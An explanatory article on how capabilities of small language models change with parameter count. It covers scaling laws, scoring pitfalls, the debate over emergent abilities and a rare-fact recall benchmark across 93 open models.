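# Capability thresholds in small language models: how specialised knowledge and deployment reasoning change with parameter count

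## Background: model size, training and how a threshold is measured

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It answers questions, writes code or calls other software by repeating this prediction. A small language model has roughly 100 million (100M) to 14 billion (14B) parameters, few enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single server. These limits are a convention. Chen and Varoquaux (2024), in *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era*, found no accepted threshold and defined "small" relatively, so BERT, an older model with 110M parameters, is small beside an 8B Llama model, which is small beside GPT-4. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models*, set the upper limit at 5B because most 7B models still ran in the cloud at the time, and noted that the limit could rise as devices gain memory.

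People who deploy small language models want to know what they lose by choosing a smaller one. A smaller model is likely to have less specialised knowledge, meaning facts about a technical or professional field that are rare in general text, because a model must either have stored those facts or look them up. It is also likely to be worse at deployment reasoning, which a model needs inside a working system to choose a configuration, place a workload, call a tool or diagnose a fault under stated constraints. Some studies report that abilities like these appear abruptly at a certain size. Whether such a finding is valid depends on what the size figure counts, how each model was trained and which test was used.

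### Parameters, total and active

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which multiply it by large grids of weights. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameter count for the usual design as about 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list. A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5B parameters by this formula. The formula leaves out the embedding table, which holds one list for every entry in the vocabulary and makes up a large share of a small model's parameters. Llama 3.2 1B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 and a width of 2,048, so its table holds about 260M weights, roughly a quarter of the nominal 1B.

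A model's name can be a misleading guide to its size. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) has 35B parameters in its language model, plus extra embeddings and a component that predicts several tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). The Qwen team's page for the model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists 57B parameters, presumably including the extras.

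The "A3B" in that name marks a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary, dense model uses every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Total parameters are all the model's weights, and active parameters are those used for any single token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), has 48 layers with 128 experts each, of which the router picks 8, so 3.3B of its 30.5B weights are active. Speed depends largely on the active count, but the machine must hold every expert, so memory use depends on the total.

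It is not obvious whether capability should be plotted against total or active parameters, and the choice can change a mixture-of-experts model's count about tenfold. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a dense 27B Qwen model and a 35B mixture-of-experts model with 3B active parameters each succeeded in 1 of 12 runs in the Qwen 3.5 generation and 4 of 12 in Qwen 3.6. The mixture-of-experts model was much faster, with a median of 619 seconds against 4,492 in the later generation. Twelve runs are too few to show that the two models are equally capable, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that only active parameters matter.

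Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model then takes less memory and usually runs faster, but may lose some accuracy. Its parameter count does not change, so an 8B model is still 8B after quantisation, though its scores may differ from those its developer reported.

### Training stages

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, describe the usual sequence. Pre-training comes first. The weights start out random, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of web pages, books and code, and after each batch an algorithm shifts the weights so that the correct tokens become more probable. Most factual knowledge probably enters at this stage, though the textbook treats the question as open. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks.

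Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on examples of a particular task. In instruction tuning, the most common kind, the examples are requests paired with good responses, and 1,000 well-chosen pairs can be enough to make a base model follow instructions. Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. In the popular low-rank method, the engineer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

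In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program compiles or a sum is correct. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. These can be plain text or, better, the larger model's full probabilities, which also show which wrong answers it rated as likely. Part of a distilled 2B model's score is due to a much larger model, and its parameter count does not reflect this.

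### Scaling laws and the logarithmic axis

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training, and lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5B parameters and found that loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, of the amount of data and of compute (the total arithmetic spent on training), as long as neither of the other factors is the bottleneck. For size the relation is L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N is the parameter count and N₀ a constant, so each doubling of size cuts the loss by about 5%. If the relation holds that far, going from 100M to 14B, a factor of 140, cuts it by about 31%. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model named Chinchilla, revised this formula by adding a minimum loss that no model can go below. They also found that a fixed amount of training compute is best used at roughly 20 training tokens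 per parameter. Developers of small models deliberately exceed that figure, because extra training lowers the loss without increasing the compute needed to run the model. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

This is why researchers plot size on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 135M to 1.35B is as long as the step from 1.35B to 13.5B. On an ordinary axis running to 14B, every model up to 1.7B would fall in the first eighth. If the loss axis is logarithmic too, a power law looks nearly straight and a departure from it appears as a bend. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions, however, that the slope differs between regimes and that the law is local and empirical. Neighbouring points near the right end of the size axis can be billions of parameters apart, so a steep line between 7B and 14B locates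 a threshold only very loosely.

Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while performance on one task improves suddenly. Researchers dispute how many of the reported sudden gains are real.

### How tests are scored, and how far to trust a score

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks one of several options. Chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 25% with four options. Under exact-match scoring, the model writes its own answer and gets credit only if the text is identical to the reference. Chance level is then close to zero, but a correct answer in different words can be marked wrong.

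Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, many tests allow several attempts. Pass@1 is the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt, and pass@k is the share answered correctly in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it only ever solves the same 30% of the questions, both are 30%. Repeated attempts also raise the score expected from guessing. Five independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 76% of the time.

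Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random sample from all the questions that the test might have contained. The standard error of a score p on n independent right-or-wrong questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Applied to tests of 100 and of 4,000 questions, the formula gives these margins:

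| | 100 questions | 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% margin around a score of 50% | ±9.8 points | ±1.5 points |
| Range in which a pure guesser lands 95% of the time (four options) | 16.5% to 33.5% | 23.7% to 26.3% |
| Gap that two models near 50% must exceed to differ reliably, scores compared separately | 13.9 points | 2.2 points |
| The same gap, compared question by question (correlation 0.5) | 9.8 points | 1.5 points |

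So a score of 32% on 100 four-option questions is not clearly above chance, while the same score on 4,000 questions is. The last row follows Miller's advice to compare two models on the same questions and analyse the differences, which removes the part of the error that comes from some questions being harder than others. The standard error is larger when questions come in groups, as they often do, because several questions about one passage, for example, carry less independent information than their number suggests. On one reading test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

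Very small tests are common in work on agents, where a single run can take an hour. In the vulnerability study, one 27B model, Qwen 3.8, solved 4 of 12 runs when served in a 16-bit number format and 8 of 12 in an 8-bit one. The coarser format may have helped, for instance by letting more runs finish inside the two-hour limit. But chance alone could explain the 33-point gap, which is only about 1.7 standard errors, and each set of 12 runs covers only four tasks.

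### What can look like a threshold

A capability threshold is a parameter count, or a narrow range of counts, below which models fail a task and above which they mostly succeed. Several things can put such a step into a chart:

- Size itself. The larger model stores or computes something that the smaller one has no room for, and the step would remain if everything else were equal.
- A change of model family or release year between two points. Llama 1 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are almost the same size, yet Meta trained them on 1, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Qwen's 27B models went from 1 to 4 solved runs out of 12 between two generations with no change in size at all. If the small models on a chart are old and the large ones new, release date passes for size.
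- The scoring rule. All-or-nothing credit on a task with many steps can hide steady improvement until the model gets nearly every step right.
- The answer format. A small model may pick the right option and then bury it in a sentence that the scoring program cannot read. The step then marks the size at which models start to obey formatting instructions. Testers can often avoid this in multiple-choice tests by reading off the probability that the model gives to each option letter.
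- Too few models. With one model each at 1B, 3B and 8B, a step between the last two could lie anywhere in a nearly threefold range, and one unusually poor 3B model would draw the same picture.

Family is the hardest of these to control for, because models from different developers differ widely. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment*, found that the best small models outperform 7B models on general tasks. A model family is a set of models of several sizes from one developer, trained with much the same data and recipe. Researchers usually compare sizes within one family, which largely holds data and recipe fixed. The strictest example is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, whose models range from 70M to 12B parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order.

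Even Pythia does not isolate size completely, because every model trains on the same text and the 70M version therefore gets about 170 times as many tokens per parameter as the 12B one. Size is even harder to isolate in commercial families, whose developers rarely publish how much data each model received or which smaller models were trained on a larger one's outputs. The design can also change with size. Hugging Face's SmolLM models share part of the attention computation between heads at 135M and 360M but not at 1.7B, and Qwen3's 8B and 14B models accept texts four times as long as its 1.7B and 4B ones. A step within one family is therefore better evidence of a size effect than a step across families, but it may still be peculiar to that family unless a second family shows it at about the same parameter count.

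### The families that recur

Alibaba's Qwen has the widest range of sizes. Its Qwen3 generation includes dense models at 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B parameters. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes this spacing as well suited to studies of scale. VentureBeat reported that the small Qwen3.5 models of March 2026 have 0.8B, 2B, 4B and 9B parameters. The largest Qwen model is a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95B of them active, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

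Meta's Llama models are mostly 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B, with one at 405B. The 1B and 3B models came in a later release, Llama 3.2, so a chart of Llama models alone can mix training recipes. Google's Gemma started at 2B in 2024 and by 2026 had reached 31B with a dense Gemma 4 model, which *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) compares with Qwen3.5. IBM's Granite includes dense and mixture-of-experts models, and *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a 2B Granite 3.1. SmolLM covers the low end, with models at 135M, 360M and 1.7B. None of these five families has models at both 135M and 14B, so a chart of the whole small range has to change developer, often at around 1B or 2B.

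## The dispute over sudden abilities: when a smooth gain looks like a jump

Scaling laws led researchers to expect steady gains from larger models, and most tasks showed them. But on some tasks, every model up to a certain size scored no better than chance, and the next larger one did far better. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

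Arithmetic is the best-known example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13B parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68B. On MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects from history to law, models of about 10B parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70B to 280B did much better. The most extreme case was Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175B, and its developers suspected the model's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design, scored above chance at 540B.

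Nearly all of these sizes are far above the small range, but they were never fixed, and Wei and colleagues did not claim they were. PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did not, possibly because it had better training data. Fine-tuning on instructions at first helped only models of 68B or more, but another group soon made it work at 11B. The size at which a jump appears therefore depends on many other factors. The dispute that followed was about whether the jumps were real.

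### The scoring explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token. That probability is therefore e^(−loss), which rises smoothly as loss falls. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the probability of credit is roughly the single-token probability raised to the power L. As the single-token probability rises, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

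Suppose a task needs five correct steps, and a series of ever larger models gets each step right 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. If errors on different steps are independent, the two ways of scoring give these results:

| Accuracy on each step | Answers with all five steps right | Average number of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 4.5 |

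Each model is 20 points better per step than the one before. All-or-nothing scoring turns these equal gains into gains of 3, 14 and 42 points, which look on a chart like an ability that suddenly appears. Scoring the same answers with partial credit gives a straight line. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because the model with 0.3 accuracy per step gets a complete answer right about once in 410 questions and so has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

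The example depends on the errors being independent. If a model tends to get either every step of a question right or none, perhaps because some questions are easier, its full-answer accuracy stays close to its per-step accuracy and rises almost as gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is not strictly true, but found that the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) reports the same contrast in trained models, whose scores jumped on items that required several correct fields and rose gradually on items with a single field.

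A cut-off in scoring can explain a jump on multiple-choice questions, but multiplication cannot, because each question has only one step. The model gets full credit as soon as the right option becomes the most probable one. On a two-option question, raising the probability of the right answer from 48% to 52% changes the score from 0 to 1. When this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps too.

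Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated many more test questions, and on these every model, even the smallest, scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy fell with answer length at about the rate the formula predicts.

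Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, though this would be less striking if most tasks used those rules anyway. Finally, they deliberately produced a jump in small models that classified handwritten characters. The models improved smoothly when scored on one image at a time, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported cases of emergence are products of the analysis, not that real emergence is impossible.

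Four models spread over a 500-fold range of sizes cannot show much of a curve's shape, whatever the metric. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) pools 77 public models from 21 families. Because families differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of training, the study places the models on a scale of general capability, computed from their scores on standard benchmarks, rather than ordering them by size. On this scale, four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent (two in arithmetic, one in unscrambling words and one in answering questions in Persian) followed smooth S-shaped curves. Results from models barely above chance were often enough to forecast where stronger models would start to improve rapidly. Forecasts from training compute were much worse. An S-curve can still be steep, so models may still go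 from failing to succeeding within a narrow range. But the result does show that five widely spaced models can make such a curve look like a break.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

A smoother metric is not always better. If the correct sum is 9,183 and a model answers 4,183, three of the four digits match, but the answer is off by 5,000. Token edit distance scores this answer as nearly correct, so it may not measure the ability to add.

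Wei and colleagues had anticipated the scoring explanation. They rescored three text-generation tasks with measures that give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this evidence by showing in simulation that two such measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, fall steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly. BLEU, for instance, is zero when no run of four words matches the reference. The two sides agree that loss can improve at model sizes where accuracy is flat, as Wei and colleagues found on six emergent tasks.

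A better test is to train many models in the same way and look for the bend in several metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300M to 32B parameters on the same mixture of text and plotted their test scores against loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and maths word problems in English and in Chinese), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the two exams, the bend also appeared in a continuous metric, the probability that the model gave to the correct option.

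This seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished under a continuous measure, the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the ideal ones (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Du and colleagues show that this score can halve without any gain in ability. On a four-option test, a model that always answers A with full confidence scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though both ignore the question. They therefore count a smooth improvement as ability only once the score falls below 0.75, and on MMLU that happened only after loss had passed the threshold. They suspect that the same holds for most of the LaMDA models, but they had to guess how the published scores were scaled. Their point about the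 baseline is convincing even if that guess is wrong.

Their results also show that the parameter count at which scores rise above chance depends on the amount of training. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, and more training text lowers the loss just as more parameters do. The 6B models trained on at most 250 billion tokens stayed near chance on MMLU, whereas the 6B model trained on 3 trillion tokens scored above it. The loss threshold of 2.2 can't be applied directly to other model families, since loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

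In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied two series of small models, with 30M to 2.4B parameters. They kept exact-match scoring, because evaluators care about that result, but measured it more finely. They sampled answers to each question until one was right, up to about 100,000 times, and calculated the model's success rate by dividing successes by attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. Before training the 2.4B model, they used the smaller models to predict its score on a programming test to within 0.05%. On several tasks, however, the success rate grew faster and faster with size, more than the usual scaling formula allows. The researchers tested whether multi-step reasoning could explain this and ruled it out. They suggest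 instead that several internal mechanisms for the same task coexist in a model, and that the better ones take over as it grows.

By late 2026 few researchers fully held either of the original positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which of the others reflect a real change in mechanism. Much of the evidence for real jumps comes from following one model through its training, which is related to comparing finished models of different sizes but is not the same.

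### Missing skills and lucky seeds

A jump can be real when a task needs several skills at once. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis from Michaud and others that training text consists of many separate subtasks, and that larger models learn more of them. A model would then fail a task until it had learned every subtask involved. The arithmetic is similar to that of the five-step example, but here the model fails because it lacks a skill the task needs, so a more lenient scoring rule does not remove the jump.

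Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed such a combination inside very small models. They used Pythia models of 14M to 410M parameters, with ten at each size that differed only in random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already occurred in the prompt. The probability a model gave to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model.

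At that moment several attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a model draws on, changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to following clear patterns. The task needed both a pattern that picked out the previous token and one that picked out the token to copy. When the researchers transferred the new patterns of the most influential heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version could also do the task. All ten models succeeded at 160M and at 410M, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier in training. A jump in training time therefore becomes a threshold in size, because when training stops the larger models have had their jump and some of the smaller ones have not. The test used single prompts and models of at most 410M parameters, so it demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence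 about harder tasks.

The failures at small sizes were partly due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used far more seeds, training 200 copies of a small model at each of a range of sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40 digits. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, whereas the most common result jumped. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. There was also a minimum size for success, well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

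Developers usually train one model at each size, so a chart of released models shows the result of only one training run per size. Suppose the chance that a trained model succeeds at a task rises gradually with size, from 30% at 1B parameters to 80% at 3B. A chart with one model of each size would then show a jump from failure to success 56% of the time, success at both sizes 24% of the time, failure at both 14% of the time, and success only at the smaller size 6% of the time.

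Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU. They took the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values with 80 different seeds, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5B copies split into two groups. One scored 25% or above, and the other scored near 0%, far below chance, because its models did not produce valid answers. The 1.5B copies all scored around 25% or higher. All the 0.5B copies did too when the questions made up more than 20% of the mixture.

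A researcher with only one copy of each size might well have reported a knowledge threshold between 0.5B and 1.5B. The sizes differed in how reliably the models learned the answer format from a limited number of examples, and more examples removed the difference. The experiment shows that a threshold on a knowledge test can have little to do with knowledge, though it used partly reset models and so does not show how the released Qwen2.5 models behave.

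### Why a user still meets a threshold

The dispute matters less to someone deploying a model. A configuration file with one wrong setting out of five may not load, so partial credit is no help. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the best metric arguably depends on what people want. If a task has five independent steps and the user needs nine in ten answers to be fully correct, the model must get each step right about 98% of the time. With twenty steps, it needs about 99.5%. The smallest model that is good enough depends on the length of the task and how many failures the user can accept. A benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to choose one.

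The right response to a threshold depends on its cause. If the errors simply multiply, small improvements in per-step accuracy have a large effect. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 nearly doubles the share of complete answers, from 17% to 33%. Retrying also helps if the user can automatically recognise a correct answer. At a per-step accuracy of 0.7, five independent attempts include a complete answer 60% of the time. If the model lacks a necessary skill, more attempts are mostly wasted, and the user has to train the model further, supply what is missing or choose another model.

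### Three checks for a reported threshold

The same checks apply to any claim that an ability starts at a certain size, such as a transition between 1B and 1.5B parameters in network decisions or a threshold at 1.6B in deductive reasoning.

1. Score the same answers with another metric. For a task with several steps, this means credit for each step. For multiple choice, it means the probability of the correct option, compared with what a model that ignores the question would get. It also helps to score easy and hard questions separately, because an average over both can create an apparent threshold, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. If the jump disappears, the scoring rule produced it, though it may still matter to a user who needs complete answers. If it remains, the scoring rule is not the whole explanation, but training data or luck may still be.

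2. Compare sizes within one family. PaLM's results at 62B show how far a different recipe can move a threshold, and the results of Du and colleagues show that the amount of training text alone can do it. Several seeds at each size would be better still, but developers rarely release them, so a second family usually has to stand in for the repeat run.

3. Test more sizes between the two points. Scores that rise step by step through the gap point to a smooth curve, and one intermediate model that falls out of line points to a peculiarity of that model. Often there is nothing to test, as in the gap between Qwen3's 0.6B and 1.7B models.

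## Rare facts: a recall test on 93 open models from 135M to 1,600B parameters

Recalling a rare fact, such as the founding year of a small museum, is about the simplest ability that might depend on a model's size, because it requires only that the weights hold the fact. In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, published a test of this kind of recall called Incompressible Knowledge Probes. Li wanted to estimate the undisclosed parameter counts of closed models such as GPT-5.5 from the number of facts they can recall. This required calibrating the test on open models, and a revised version from the summer of 2026 covers 93 of them, from a SmolLM2 model with 135M parameters to a DeepSeek model with 1,600B.

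Among these models, average accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count and shows no threshold, but individual kinds of fact have thresholds at very different model sizes. The average trend among open models is much more robust than Li's estimates for closed models, which proved fragile.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly for the two easiest tiers, since it can only write questions it can answer. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ask for things like the founding year of a university or the country of a mountain. In 345 more, the model being tested must name a computer scientist's research subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten. Tiers 5 to 7 consist entirely of Wikidata and researcher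 questions.

Li set the difficulty by giving each question to six reference models of increasing strength. The first one to answer correctly determined the tier.

| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Composer of the Enigma Variations |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
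| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1,000B) | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill |

Li then removed questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as arithmetic on dates. Li also removed machine learning researchers, because training text covers them unusually well. Questions with ambiguous names gained a qualifier, such as a country or region. A later automatic check flagged 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared the name, and the final scores use the other 1,311.

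Each model answered every question once, with random sampling turned off, and Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers. A correct answer earned one point. Naming a researcher's subfield without supporting detail earned half a point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing. A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores, so easy facts such as the capital of Norway count as much as obscure ones such as Tadekho Hill.

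The best-fitting line through the 93 models is

accuracy = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N),

with accuracy in percent and N in billions of parameters. The line gives about 24% for a 1B model and 40% for a 10B model, and each doubling of size adds 4.8 points. Its R² is 0.910, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li also used the line in reverse, leaving out one model at a time and estimating its size from its score. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval extends about threefold in either direction. A score can therefore tell a 1B model from a 10B one, but it cannot reliably tell 3B from 7B.

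### Scores of the models under 10B

Li tested 25 models with fewer than 10B parameters. The table gives their scores in percent. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B reasoned in writing before they answered.

| Model | All tiers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 12.5 | 48 | 23 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 14.3 | 30 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 12 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 28.4 | 82 | 54 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 18 |
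| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.0 | 94 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 11.0 | 47 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 14.1 | 46 | 42 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.4 | 81 | 48 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.6 | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 30.1 | 95 | 80 | 17 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 30.0 | 91 | 74 | 26 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.0 | 94 | 72 | 17 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
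| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.8 | 95 | 88 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3B | 36.5 | 96 | 89 | 40 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 28.9 | 92 | 73 | 26 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.0 | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 34.8 | 99 | 88 | 34 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 | 93 | 88 | 45 | 19 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Command R7B | 36.4 | 96 | 84 | 42 | 19 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.4 | 98 | 97 | 31 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
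| Llama 3 8B | 43.8 | 98 | 96 | 61 | 36 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ministral 8B | 45.9 | 97 | 97 | 64 | 34 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 97 | 94 | 55 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.1 | 98 | 95 | 68 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 34.0 | 98 | 91 | 39 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every model of 1B or more answers more than 80% of tier 1 questions correctly. On tier 2, the 1B models get about half right, and the 7B to 9B models get 84% to 97%. Small models differ most on tier 3, where scores range from 9% at 1B to 68% for the best 9B model. These tier 3 scores are the relevant ones when choosing between 3B and 8B for a task that needs moderately specialised facts. No model under 10B gets more than 36% on tier 4.

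The last three columns are mostly noise. SmolLM2 360M scored 18% on tier 7, slightly above GPT-5's 17%, but it cannot know more obscure facts than GPT-5. Half the questions in that tier are about computer scientists, where correctly guessing the subfield earns half a point, so a small model that never refuses to answer gets many half points. Guesses like these probably explain much of why the fitted line puts that model at about 2B parameters, five times its real size.

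The rows for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B need separate caution because these reference models were used to sort the questions into tiers. Tier 2 is by definition made of questions that the 0.5B model got wrong, so the method produces that model's fall from 94% to 15%. The same is true of the 7B model's fall from 97% to 31% between tiers 2 and 3. A score of 31% is surprisingly high for a tier this model was supposed to fail, which suggests that the sorting was rough.

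Two families show the same pattern without any change of developer. These are the scores on tiers 2 to 4 in Google's Gemma 3 models and Meta's Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and 3.1 (8B and 70B):

| Tier | Gemma 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B | Llama 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 48 | 79 | 94 | 98 | 60 | 88 | 96 | 99 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 26 | 48 | 64 | 13 | 31 | 51 | 81 |
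| 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 24 | 36 | 5 | 7 | 26 | 57 |

Llama and Gemma models both pass 50% on tier 2 at around 1B and on tier 3 at roughly 8B to 13B. On tier 4, Llama passes 50% somewhere between 8B and 70B, while Gemma is still below 50% at 27B. The close agreement between two developers' models strongly suggests that size is the main explanation.

Training recipe still matters a lot. Among models with 7B to 9B parameters, overall accuracy ranges from 34.0% for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano to 45.9% for Ministral 8B. On the fitted line, a 12-point gap corresponds to a five- or sixfold difference in size. Ministral 3B also beats Qwen2.5 7B and Nemotron Nano 9B, so choosing by parameter count alone can lead to the less accurate model.

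### Why the average is a straight line

Scores on each tier follow their own S-curve, climbing steeply from almost nothing right to almost everything right as models grow past a certain size. In Li's fits, a tenfold increase in size adds 7 points on tier 1, 14 on tier 2, 28 on tier 3, 30 on tier 4, 22 on tier 5, 8 on tier 6 and 2 on tier 7. Most of the 93 models are already near the top on tier 1 and still near the bottom on tier 7, so both curves look flat over this range. The seven gains average 15.9 points, which is the slope of the overall line.

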